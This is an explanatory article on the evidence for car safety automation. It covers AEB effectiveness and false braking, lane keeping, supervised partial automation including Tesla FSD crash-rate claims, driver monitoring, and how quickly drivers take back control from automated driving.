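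A likely reason is inattention. Long experience may help a driver read traffic, but not while the driver is looking at a phone. PARTS found no clear difference in AEB's effectiveness between distracted drivers and others, so the crash data don't directly confirm this explanation. The records may be too poor to show a difference, because police often have to rely on drivers to admit that they were distracted.

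It is also unclear why older drivers benefit less. PARTS speculates that they may more often meet situations that are difficult for AEB, such as another car cutting in just ahead. PARTS found no clear variation in benefit by age in crashes with moderate or worse injuries, but there were far fewer of these crashes.

None of these studies recorded experience or measured skill. Age doesn't establish experience, since a 40-year-old may have held a licence for only a month, and the police reports don't show how skilled a driver is. A skilled driver who rarely gets into emergencies would have fewer crashes for AEB to prevent, as the middle-aged drivers do. It is not known whether AEB would still prevent half of those crashes, but skill at braking seems unlikely to help much in crashes where the driver never brakes.

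### Braking early and braking wrongly

The earlier AEB brakes, the more crashes it can avoid, but the more often it will brake unnecessarily. Two seconds before a possible collision, the car ahead may be about to turn off, or the driver may be about to change lanes, and most such situations end harmlessly. Half a second before impact, a collision is much more certain, but the car has much less distance in which to stop.

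This trade-off gets harder as speed increases. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² can stop for a stationary obstacle only if it starts braking at least v/16 seconds before it would hit the obstacle, where v is its speed in m/s. Steering around the obstacle takes about 0.8 seconds at any speed, on a simple estimate of the time needed to move 2 m sideways at 6 m/s², which is √(2 × 2/6).

| Speed | Last moment to brake | Last moment to steer |
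|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 0.7 s before impact | 0.8 s before impact |
| 72 km/h | 1.25 s | 0.8 s |
| 130 km/h | 2.3 s | 0.8 s |

At 40 km/h, AEB can still stop the car in time if it waits until the driver can no longer avoid a collision by steering. At 130 km/h, it would have to start braking fully about 1.4 seconds before that point. An attentive driver who was planning to change lanes would find the car braking hard unnecessarily, possibly with a lorry close behind. These times leave out how long the brakes take to build up force and the room a driver needs to straighten up after swerving, but including them would not change the pattern.

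Partial braking is a compromise that does little harm if the car ahead turns off after all, and in the earlier example it reduced the impact speed by 21 km/h.

Slippery roads make the problem worse because the car has to brake earlier. A car travelling at 72 km/h that can brake at only 2 m/s² has to start braking 5 seconds before it would hit the vehicle ahead. Few systems could brake that early without constant false alarms. In the 2026 PARTS figures, the raw reduction in crashes into the vehicle ahead works out at 58% on dry roads and 54% on wet ones, but only 25% on snow or slush and 22% on ice or frost. PARTS cautions that its report did not measure effectiveness directly, and part of the gap may exist because AEB is less common in some regions. Snow can also interfere with the sensors.

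Curves produced a similar but smaller drop, from 58% on straight roads to 43%. PARTS estimated that AEB's effectiveness fell by about 4 percentage points for every extra 1,000 pounds (454 kg) of maximum loaded weight, and it found no clear benefit in heavy-duty pickups. Heavier vehicles may need more distance to stop, but pickups also differ from cars in who drives them and how.

### False braking

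Engineers distinguish false braking, when there is no hazard, from unneeded braking, when the hazard is real but the driver has it under control. Both are a problem because real emergencies are rare. Cars without AEB have a police-reported crash into the vehicle ahead about once every 4.5 million miles. If AEB braked falsely once every 100,000 miles, it would do so about 45 times for every such crash the car would have had without it.

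Some designs have been faulty enough to be recalled. In 2015, Honda recalled Acura models that could brake hard when the car ahead accelerated away beside a metal fence or guardrail. Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars in 2021 after a software update caused false warnings and unnecessary braking. In 2024, NHTSA widened an investigation to about 3 million Honda CR-Vs and Accords after roughly 1,300 reports of cars braking with nothing in the way. Some of those reports involved crashes.

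That is about one report for every 2,300 cars, but complaints are a poor measure of how often the fault occurs. Most people who experience one unexplained jolt probably never tell a regulator, while news of an investigation prompts others to complain. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to record every activation over a known number of miles and check the video for a hazard. The US rule adopted in 2024 to make AEB compulsory, which also limits off switches, covers only two situations in which cars must not brake hard, when there is a steel plate in the road and when the car is passing between two parked cars.

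The mileage study by PARTS found that other vehicles ran into the back of cars with AEB 6% less often than cars without it (95% confidence interval, 1% to 10%). If false braking caused many collisions, we would expect these crashes to be more common in cars with AEB. A more cautious calculation, which treated each vehicle separately, widened the interval to between 14% less often and 3% more often.

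Even at the unfavourable end of the range, a 3% increase would mean about 13 extra crashes per billion miles. AEB prevents about 110 crashes into the vehicle ahead over the same distance, so it would still prevent around eight times as many crashes as it caused. But the data could understate the harm if owners of cars with AEB are more careful and so less likely to be struck for other reasons. The data also covered only two models from each carmaker, so a serious fault in one system might not show up in the average.

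This comparison covers AEB as a whole and does not show that a driver should accept every intervention. If the brakes come on for a shadow on an empty motorway, pressing the accelerator is the right response. But AEB is most useful when the driver is not looking at the road, and a driver who is not looking cannot tell that the braking is unnecessary.

### Why lane keeping prevents fewer crashes

Lane keeping uses a camera to find the lane markings and estimate where the car will cross them. If the driver has not indicated, the system steers the car gently back or brakes the wheels on one side. A warning system only alerts the driver, while lane centring steers continuously and often works with cruise control. In the January 2025 study, the warning alone had no clear effect on crashes in which a single car left the road, but lane keeping reduced them by about 5%.

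Lane keeping may have a greater benefit in the worst crashes. Using fatal crashes from 2016 to 2022, NHTSA estimated that models with lane keeping were 24% less likely to be in a fatal crash after leaving the road. The 95% confidence interval, 2% to 42%, includes the 12% reduction that PARTS found in fatal and serious crashes when cars also had lane centring. Lane keeping should help when a driver falls asleep and drifts off a fast road, and such crashes are often severe.

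Many drivers switch lane keeping off. In the 2023 dealership observations mentioned earlier, it was on in 76% of cars, compared with 93% for AEB. In similar checks in 2016, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found only 51% of lane systems switched on. Unlike AEB, which most drivers rarely notice, lane keeping may tug at the wheel several times on an ordinary trip, for example when the driver moves over to give a cyclist more room.

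However, drivers switching systems off explains only a small part of the difference between the two systems. If 76% of drivers left lane keeping on and the whole 5% reduction came from them, their crashes fell by about 7%. If only 51% left it on, the figure would be 10%. The same correction raises AEB's reduction from 49% to 53%. This assumes that drivers who switch a system off are as likely to crash as those who don't, but the gap would still be wide even if that assumption were far off.

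A more important reason may be that many cars leave the road in ways that gentle steering cannot prevent. In *Characterization of Lane Keeping and Departure Scenarios Using Large-Scale Naturalistic Driving Data*, Ali, Terranova and colleagues (2026) studied recordings of everyday driving and found that loss of control preceded 22% of crashes in which the vehicle left the road and 69% of those in which it left its lane. Once the tyres are sliding, ESC is more likely to help than lane keeping.

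Ali and colleagues found that most lane departures were at an angle of less than 2°, while crashes and near-crashes involved larger angles and lower speeds. At 100 km/h, a car drifting at 1° takes about two seconds to cross a metre of hard shoulder. At 5° it takes 0.4 seconds, which leaves little time for a small steering correction or for the driver to respond to a warning.

On some roads, lane keeping systems cannot find the lane. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) identifies faded markings and low contrast among the main causes of failure. On curved roads, the systems strayed further from their intended path than human drivers did, particularly in tight bends. An ordinary attentive driver still seems to do better at this task than the assistance fitted to many cars.

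PARTS found that cars with lane keeping and centring made up an unexpectedly large share of road-departure crashes on roads with three lanes, or with five or more. Poor markings can't fully explain this, because many of these are major roads, where the markings should be good. The earlier study also found that lane centring helped least where the speed limit was 65 mph or higher. PARTS had no convincing explanation for either result.

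Lane keeping leaves the driver more in control than AEB does, because anyone holding the wheel can easily overpower it. This makes its mistakes less dangerous, since an attentive driver can correct a wrong steering input at once. But it also limits how much the system can help a driver who has fallen asleep. Even if it steers the car back into the lane several times, the driver still has to wake up before the lane markings end.

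## Supervising a car that steers and brakes itself

Partial automation steers and controls speed for long stretches, while the driver watches the road and steps in when the system makes a mistake. Early versions in Nissan and BMW cars did not clearly improve safety beyond what AEB and lane keeping already provided. Drivers look away from the road more when such a system is on. Tesla's own figures show about half as many serious crashes with its system on as with a person driving, but drivers may use the system in easier conditions.

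### From driving to watching

In an ordinary car, the driver has to notice a hazard and respond to it. With partial automation, the driver also has to judge whether the car is about to respond. Suppose the system normally starts braking 5 seconds before the car would reach a stationary queue, but this time it doesn't. In the earlier example of a car at 100 km/h, the driver had to notice the hazard at least 3.2 seconds before impact. The driver therefore has 1.8 seconds from the usual braking point to realise that the car isn't going to brake.

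People are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more after the first half hour. If a car makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, its driver will spend about 150 hours on the motorway between mistakes.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then ask people to monitor the automation and handle whatever it can't. Those situations tend to be the hardest, and operators face them with less recent practice than if they had been doing the job all along.

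A better system does not necessarily solve this, because the number of crashes it causes also depends on the driver:

crashes from system mistakes per mile = dangerous mistakes per mile × share the driver fails to correct

If a new version makes a tenth as many mistakes, but drivers come to trust it and miss 20% of its mistakes instead of 2%, the crash rate stays the same. These numbers are illustrative, and drivers may not relax that much. The system could also prevent crashes by keeping a steady gap and staying in its lane when the driver's attention lapses.

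### Insurance claims and police reports

Some of the clearest evidence comes from a 2021 study by the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). HLDI compared insurance claims for cars with and without Nissan's ProPILOT Assist or BMW's Driving Assistant Plus. Nissan Rogues with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB) had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than Rogues without them (IIHS, 2024). Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction.

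On BMW and Mini models, the warning and AEB reduced these claims by 13%, and cars that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. The larger reduction may not be due to cruise control, because the BMWs that had it also had a more capable version of AEB. Driving Assistant Plus, which adds lane centring, brought no clear further benefit.

Insurance claims are an imprecise measure of a motorway system because they include minor collisions in car parks. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, used police reports from 17 US states to study the same models. She counted only crashes that partial automation might prevent, and compared motorways with roads that have speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use the systems.

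The table shows how much lower the crash rate was with partial automation than with AEB or lane keeping alone. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets, and a negative number means a higher crash rate.

| Cars and type of crash | Motorways | Roads up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, hitting the vehicle ahead | 26% (0 to 45) | 43% (20 to 59) |
| Nissan, leaving the lane | 25% (0 to 44) | 31% (7 to 49) |
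| BMW, leaving the lane | 11% (−17 to 32) | No clear difference |

The reduction was at least as large on slow roads as on motorways, although it should have been larger on motorways if ProPILOT Assist were preventing these crashes. Something else about the cars or their owners probably explains part of it. Better headlights may contribute, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good ones. On motorways after dark, Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 43% fewer lane-departure crashes than Rogues with lane keeping alone (confidence interval 6% to 65%). Better headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15%, which is much less than 43% but within that interval.

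Cicchino knew how far the cars had travelled, but not on which roads. If buyers of ProPILOT Assist did more of their driving on motorways, they would have fewer crashes on slow roads because they drove there less, and the study would understate any benefit on motorways. So the comparison with slow roads is a good reason to doubt the system's benefit, but it doesn't prove that the system had no effect.

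The studies also lacked data on whether the system was on. In a field test that Cicchino cites, drivers used Volvo's version for only 8% to 20% of their motorway miles on average. If a system halved crashes while it was on, but drivers used it for a fifth of their motorway miles, their motorway crashes would fall by only 10%. The Nissan analysis included 69 lane-departure crashes in cars with partial automation, far too few to detect such a small effect.

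Even an excellent system for motorway driving could prevent only a small share of all crashes. According to Cicchino, the relevant types of crash on interstate highways made up 6% of police-reported US crashes in 2021. If drivers used the system half the time, it could prevent at most 3% of police-reported crashes, and AEB and lane keeping already prevent some of those.

Newer data have not shown a clear benefit from adding lane centring. In the PARTS data, cars that also had lane centring had about the same overall reduction in road-departure crashes as those with lane keeping alone. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports that, among Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023, those with the largest package had 39% fewer property damage claims, while those with AEB alone had 13% fewer. But the largest package did not include lane centring, and it did include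 a newer version of AEB and automatic braking in reverse. The Nissan and BMW systems were early designs, and current ones may be better.

### Where drivers look

Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found no overall difference in mental workload between supervising a partially automated car and driving manually. Drivers looked at the road less and elsewhere more when the system was on, by about half a standard deviation, which is usually considered a medium-sized effect. Vasta and Biondi found signs of publication bias in the workload results but not in the gaze results.

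Looking around can be useful. In one simulator experiment, drivers with partial automation spent more time than manual drivers looking at clues to what the traffic would do next, but also more time looking at a distracting task.

The evidence that drivers turn more to other activities, such as using a phone, is weaker. The increase was large in three groups tested in simulators (0.76 standard deviations) but small and not statistically significant in seven groups on real roads (0.11). Drivers in simulators know they can't be hurt, so the road studies are probably a better guide to ordinary behaviour.

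Some of the longer road studies suggest that drivers become more relaxed as they get used to the system. When researchers observed ten drivers for four weeks, phone handling with the system on increased only in the later part of that period. Another study followed 19 drivers for up to a year and found that they looked away from the road for longer and were more likely to browse on a phone when the system was on. But a third study found more visual or manual distraction in a group of 30 drivers and no difference in a group of 120.

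Laboratory research on vigilance predicts that drivers will respond more slowly as a drive goes on. Three studies found that reactions to a test signal slowed more with partial automation than in manual driving. Others found signs of the opposite, so the laboratory finding does not hold consistently in cars.

Some evidence favours the systems. Cicchino cites a study of Cadillac drivers in everyday traffic. They braked hard less often with General Motors' hands-free Super Cruise on than when driving themselves or using adaptive cruise control in similar conditions. Steadier driving may prevent some emergencies. But a driver who sees trouble ahead may switch the system off before braking, and the hard braking then counts as manual driving.

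### What crash investigators have found

In 2018, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's older partial automation, steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier. The driver did not brake or steer away, and he died. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him.

NHTSA closed a much larger investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes. It identified 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data to judge, the hazard was visible for at least 5 seconds before impact. An attentive driver at 100 km/h could have stopped in that time on a dry road. NHTSA also found 111 crashes in which the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

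These findings suggest that many drivers were not supervising properly, but they come only from crashes. When a driver corrects the car in time, there is no crash to investigate, so the findings can't show how often supervision works.

US carmakers must report certain crashes to NHTSA if a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds before impact. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 950 Tesla crashes from January to September 2026 in which driver assistance was on and airbags deployed, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. Motorhead argues that crashes have increased faster than miles driven with the system on, but much of the growth could reflect greater use of the system. A larger share of those miles is also now on city streets, where crashes are more frequent.

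Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe three more fatal crashes that appeared in the same records in November. FSD, short for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is Tesla's newer system, which works on city streets as well as motorways and still requires the driver to watch the road.

Outsiders can learn little from these reports about who or what was at fault. Senator Markey's office (2026) complains in a letter that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details. NHTSA also doesn't require carmakers to report how far their cars have travelled, so no one can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

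### Tesla's published crash rates

Tesla publishes its own crash rates, and in November 2025 it said that cars using FSD had seven times fewer major collisions than the US average. On motorways, it reported one major collision every 8.9 million miles with FSD, compared with a US average of one every 1.5 million. Teslas driven manually with AEB and similar features active had one every 5 million.

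The safety researcher Koopman argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the last figure is the right one to use, because the question is whether turning FSD on makes the same kind of car safer. Using it reduces the advantage on motorways from 5.9 times to 1.8 times. The average US car is more than 12 years old, and many cars of that age lack AEB.

The US average also uses a different definition of a crash. For its own cars, Tesla identifies major collisions mostly by whether an airbag or similar device deployed. For the US average, it counts vehicles in crashes where at least one car was towed, and many of those crashes are less severe. (Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026) describes the baseline as all US crashes, including minor ones, which doesn't match Tesla's published method.) The senators note in their letter that Tesla could have used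 federal data on airbag deployments instead.

Road type is also a problem, because the federal data had no matching split between motorways and other roads, so Tesla estimated one from the crash pattern of its own cars. Tesla replies that tow-away crashes were the closest match available and that the most direct evidence is the comparison with its own manually driven cars.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a document supporting its application for European approval, makes that comparison separately for each type of road. It covers North America from January to October 2025.

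| Road | Major collisions per million miles with FSD | Driven manually, with active safety features | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 0.12 | 0.21 | 45% (34 to 54) |
| Main roads | 0.14 | 0.46 | 69% (55 to 78) |
| Busier town roads | 0.38 | 0.76 | 50% (41 to 57) |
| Local streets | 0.60 | 1.00 | 40% (21 to 55) |

With all roads pooled, FSD appears to have 61% fewer major collisions than manual driving. Weighting the manual crash rates by the mix of roads on which people used FSD lowers this to 49%. Road type therefore explains some, but far from all, of the apparent advantage. Comparing driving within the same fleet also avoids the mismatch in crash definitions and most of the difference in age.

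The choice of conditions is harder to rule out. Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty. People may drive themselves in heavy rain or at difficult junctions, which would leave FSD with the easier miles. Koopman mentions reports that FSD switches off in sun glare, which is also dangerous for human drivers. Drivers who use FSD may also differ from those who don't.

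Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on within 5 seconds before impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over in a bad situation and crashes 6 seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. But to explain the whole 49%, the shorter window would have to leave out about 370 crashes, nearly as many as the 382 Tesla counted. That seems unlikely, though leaving out fewer crashes could still exaggerate the benefit.

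Severe crashes can also destroy the equipment that reports them. The missing reports would make Teslas look safer relative to the US average, but they should affect the figures for manual driving and FSD alike.

Tesla also reports no collisions caused by FSD in 793,000 miles of testing by its engineers in Europe. This adds little evidence of safety, because manually driven Teslas in North America would average only about 0.4 major collisions over that distance.

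The reduction of about half is more favourable than the Nissan and BMW results. It could be real, since FSD is a newer and more capable system. But it was measured with drivers correcting FSD's mistakes, so it can't show how often FSD would crash if nobody could override it.

### Monitoring and reminders

The car can try to detect when drivers stop watching the road and regain their attention. Some systems use sensors in the steering to detect hands on the wheel. Others use a camera to follow the driver's head or eyes, which is more informative because a driver can hold the wheel while reading a message.

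According to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), a good system should give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a visual warning, within 10 seconds of detecting that the driver is not looking at the road or not ready to steer. Before 20 seconds, it should add a third kind or begin to slow the car. If the driver still does not respond, it should start slowing the car by 35 seconds, call for help and keep the driver from turning it back on for the rest of the drive.

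IIHS engineers covered the camera, looked down and held a foam block the size of a phone to see how the cars would react. They rated one of the first 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The best system, on a Lexus, began its alerts after 4 seconds and its emergency slowdown after 16. Seven systems gave no double alert within the first 15 seconds. Several carmakers were already changing their software, so these ratings may not describe current cars.

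Even a good reminder is slow compared with an emergency. A car at 100 km/h travels 278 m in 10 seconds, about three times its stopping distance. Reminders can make long lapses less common, but they can't help a driver who looks down for two seconds just before the automation fails. A camera also can't easily detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is paying attention to it.

Tesla reports that, of 513 million lane changes with FSD, only 2.5% came within 7 seconds after a warning to the driver from its monitoring system. This could mean that drivers were attentive, or that the system rarely detected when they weren't. Koopman considers Tesla's monitoring too permissive.

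It is difficult to show that monitoring drivers prevents crashes. In the Mazda study, adding a feature that detects tired or distracted drivers did not reduce insurance claims further. However, the feature worked only after about 20 minutes of fairly fast driving, so it may have had few chances to help.

Slowing the car for an unresponsive driver can create a new risk if the car stops in a traffic lane. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two cars that had stopped on freeways before the impact. These cases show that a stationary car on a fast road is not necessarily safe, though they do not on their own establish that a safeguard stopped the cars.

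### Steering together

Cooperative steering is another way to keep drivers involved. It stays on when the driver makes a small correction. In other designs, the same correction turns off lane centring, and the driver may have to switch it back on.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey of 1,260 people who regularly used partial automation. Ford's and Nissan's systems allowed cooperative steering, while General Motors' and Tesla's did not. Participants watched clips of motorway driving and said what they would do. In one, they came up behind a pickup towing a trailer, with its wheels touching the lane line. In another, the pickup was weaving.

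Owners of cooperative systems were 26% more likely than the others to say they would steer to one side of their lane when passing the steady pickup, and 40% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. For the weaving pickup, the figures were 29% and 48%. Mueller, who led the study, suggests that people are less willing to step in when they know they will have to reactivate the system each time.

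These were survey answers, and people may behave differently on the road. Owners of different makes may also have had different habits to begin with. Even on an empty road with no hazard, owners of cooperative systems were 36% more likely to say they would steer to one side, so danger alone can't explain the difference in willingness to steer.

Most participants believed that their system would keep helping after a small steering movement, whether or not it would. This belief is dangerous if lane centring switches off after such a movement, because the driver may nudge the wheel, relax and not realise that nobody is steering. NHTSA identified 111 crashes that occurred after drivers had inadvertently switched off Autopilot's steering, which suggests that this does happen. Cooperative steering would remove this risk for small corrections, but a driver who wants full control still needs a quick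 and obvious way to take it.

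## Taking back control from automated driving

Conditional automation lets drivers stop watching the road, but they must take over when the car signals them to. In experiments, they start steering or braking an average of 2.7 seconds after the signal, but they can take 8 seconds or more to understand the traffic around them. Experienced drivers take over no faster than novices, although they usually control the car more steadily afterwards. Practising takeovers makes drivers faster.

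### From the signal to stable control

Suppose the driver is reading on a tablet when the car sounds a chime and shows a takeover request. The driver has to notice the signal, look up, put the tablet down, take the wheel and find the pedals. The driver also has to work out where other vehicles are and how fast they are moving, choose between braking and steering, act, and then settle into normal driving. Some of these steps overlap, since the driver can reach for the wheel while still searching the road.

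Researchers disagree about when a takeover is complete. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, distinguishes the first sign of physical readiness, such as a hand on the wheel, from the first conscious input. Experimenters usually count an input as conscious once the driver has turned the wheel more than 2° or pressed the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

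Drivers seem to return their hands to the wheel partly by reflex. In studies that Liang and colleagues cite, the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly varied between situations. *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a harder distracting task made the takeover worse but did not delay drivers in putting their hands on the wheel. Hands on the wheel are therefore weak evidence that the driver has understood the scene.

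A driver who looks up and sees a stationary car may deliberately swerve too early, before checking the next lane. According to research that Schnebelen and colleagues cite, drivers taking over control look mostly at the road ahead and often neglect their mirrors.

Drivers take longer still to settle back into manual driving. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues cite a study in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they watched the road ahead as much as in normal manual driving. A car at 100 km/h travels 417 m in 15 seconds.

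### Takeover times in 129 studies

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest analysis of takeover times. It combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which gave 520 average times for different groups and conditions. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

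The table shows how much the average takeover time changed when experimenters varied one condition and kept the others the same.

| Condition | Change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s slower |
| Visual task with the hands free | 0.29 s slower |
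| Request that the driver could anticipate | 0.54 s faster |
| Takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 s faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies, so they are less certain than the others.

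Drivers given more time to take over do so more slowly, partly because they have no reason to hurry and check the mirrors or adjust their seat first. A slow takeover can therefore be a careful one. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or steered too hard, which can be dangerous.

Drivers also tend to take back control faster when they are supposed to be watching the road. In a statistical model that kept other conditions the same, Zhang and colleagues estimated that drivers took an average of 1.62 seconds with partial automation, which requires them to watch the road, and 2.15 seconds with conditional automation, which does not.

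Age had no consistent effect on how quickly drivers took back control. The 2025 preprint of a review by Liang and colleagues lists an experiment in which older drivers took 2.41 seconds in light traffic and younger drivers took 2.58. In another, where the drivers had been reading and the situation was not urgent, older drivers took 4.33 seconds and younger drivers took 3.61. Older people may have slower reflexes but also be more inclined to take over promptly.

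Average takeover times are a poor guide to safety because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied much more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer. Some participants in these experiments never responded, and the studies left them out of their averages, so the published times make drivers look faster than they were.

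### What experience adds

Most experiments that compare novices with experienced drivers find that they differ in how well they take over, but not in how quickly. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Are novice drivers competent to take over control*, tested 24 novices and 24 experienced drivers in a simulator with time budgets of 5 and 7 seconds. The groups had similar takeover times and came about equally close to a collision. The experienced drivers made smoother evasive manoeuvres, mainly because they controlled their speed better.

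However, experienced drivers lost this advantage when a visual task had taken their eyes off the road. This is discouraging for conditional automation, whose main attraction is that drivers can look away. The result suggests that part of experienced drivers' skill depends on having followed the traffic beforehand.

Dai, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Driving Experience and Traffic Density on the Performance of Takeover*, also found that experience improves control. In a moving simulator, 26 novices and 25 experienced drivers took over in two conflicts with other traffic, at densities of 10 and 30 vehicles per kilometre. The experienced drivers strayed less from their lane and had lower sideways acceleration. Some drivers turned the wheel sharply or with one hand, which put them in a position where the airbag might injure them.

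Dai and colleagues found that drivers took over sooner in denser traffic, which contradicts earlier research. *Taking Over Control From Highly Automated Vehicles in Complex Traffic Situations* (2016) reports an experiment in which 72 people drove at densities of 0, 10 and 20 vehicles per kilometre. Traffic slowed their takeovers and led to more collisions. Dai and colleagues suggest that differences in driving culture may explain the conflict. The results may also differ because the earlier experiment included an empty road, where drivers could swerve without looking for a gap. When there is already some traffic, adding more may lead drivers to brake at once because they can see that there is no gap.

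Experience may also help drivers recognise danger after they look up. Wright, Samuel and colleagues (2016), in *Experienced drivers are quicker to achieve situation awareness than inexperienced drivers*, alerted drivers 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before they reached a place where a hazard might be hidden. In an earlier experiment, younger drivers who had been doing another task had needed at least 8 seconds to anticipate hazards as well as people who had been driving throughout. Middle-aged drivers needed less time and anticipated more hazards overall. The groups differed in age as well as experience, but the result fits experienced drivers' advantage in hazard perception tests.

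Some studies find no benefit from driving experience. *Exploring Transitional Automation with New and Old Drivers* (2016) reports no significant differences between new drivers, other adults and seniors in how they drove after the switch. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, an experiment on a research version of a surgical robot, found no link between driving experience and awareness, takeover time or collisions. It suggests that automation removes the advantage of experience because everyone has stopped driving. But the published statistics imply only about 15 participants. The correlation between experience and collisions was 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.48 to 0.55, so experience could have had a large effect in either direction.

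### A takeover that nearly half the drivers failed

Schnebelen and colleagues gave 113 drivers a much harder test, once each. A simulated car drove itself at 110 km/h behind another vehicle while the driver read from a screen. After about six minutes, the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car 8 seconds away. Two faster cars were approaching in the other lane, and the first entered the driver's blind spot 3 seconds after the takeover request.

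Fifty of the drivers crashed, mostly by moving into a lane that wasn't clear and hitting the first of the faster cars. Lack of time to stop can't explain most of these crashes. With brakes capable of 8 m/s², a driver could have waited 6 seconds before braking fully and still stopped behind the stationary car. Of the 63 who avoided a crash, 41 stopped or slowed down a lot and let both cars pass.

The researchers then looked for what predicted success. Drivers who were better at remembering a sequence of positions on a grid were more likely to succeed, perhaps because they could keep track of more vehicles. Driving an extra 17,600 km a year was also associated with about 24% better odds of avoiding a crash, after allowing for the abilities in the model. Age and years since getting a licence did not improve the prediction.

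The mileage result is fragile. On its own, mileage did not clearly separate the drivers who crashed from those who didn't. The researchers also chose the best of 32,767 combinations of measures, and a search that large can pick out chance patterns. Their final model classified 71% of the drivers correctly, while predicting that everyone would succeed would have been right for 56%.

These experiments measured experience rather than skill. A racing driver might swerve more precisely around the stationary car, but would still have to notice the car in the blind spot first. Police drivers' wider scanning might help more, if they still scanned that way after several minutes of reading.

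Bazilinskyy and colleagues studied eight Dutch driving assessors, professionals who train driving examiners. The assessors rode through real traffic jams in a car that appeared to drive itself, though a hidden human was driving. They were free to look away, but they generally kept watching the traffic and stayed ready to act. They may have been more attentive than usual because they had to describe their thoughts aloud with an experimenter sitting beside them. If experts behave this way in their own cars, they will be better prepared for a takeover but gain little free time from the automation.

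### Practice and training

The one-second improvement between a first and a second takeover is larger than any difference in speed found between novice and experienced drivers. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* reports that people with less experience of automated driving take longer to take over. Taking over seems to be partly a separate skill that ordinary driving doesn't teach.

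Rydström, Mullaart and Novakazi, in *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, found a similar improvement on real roads. Twenty people drove a car with simulated automation in rush-hour traffic near San Francisco. They resumed control faster with practice, and Rydström and colleagues conclude that drivers need several takeovers before they can resume control easily.

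Schnebelen and colleagues describe a comparison of written instructions, tutorials and practical training. People who had practised took over faster than the others but did not look around any more effectively. In the emergency with two approaching cars, such training might only have led drivers to swerve sooner. A better course would also teach them to check the mirrors and to brake when they are unsure whether the next lane is clear.

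Practice also biases the results of takeover studies. In 92 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the same people took part under more than one condition, often with several takeovers. Car owners may go months before their first urgent request to take over, so they are likely to be slower than the averages suggest.

### Does manual skill fade?

Drivers seem to lose some of their skill for a short time after every long spell of automation. Schnebelen and colleagues cite a brain-imaging experiment whose authors suggest that drivers coordinate their eyes and hands less efficiently just after a takeover than after driving manually for a while. This loss should pass as drivers get used to the controls again, but an emergency may be over by then.

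A lasting loss of driving skill over months or years is harder to establish. Bainbridge argued that industrial operators get worse at tasks they rarely do, which would imply a similar loss in drivers. The mileage result also suggests one. If skill depended only on having learned to drive long ago, years since getting a licence should have predicted success better than recent driving did.

As a rough illustration, someone who drives 20,000 km a year might use automation for 12,000 km of it. If Schnebelen and colleagues' estimate reflected only the effect of practice, that driver's odds of handling the emergency in their study would fall by about 14%. But people who drive a lot may differ in other ways, such as being more confident or working as professional drivers. To measure the loss of skill directly, researchers would need to test the same drivers before and after a long period of using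 automation, alongside others who kept driving manually.

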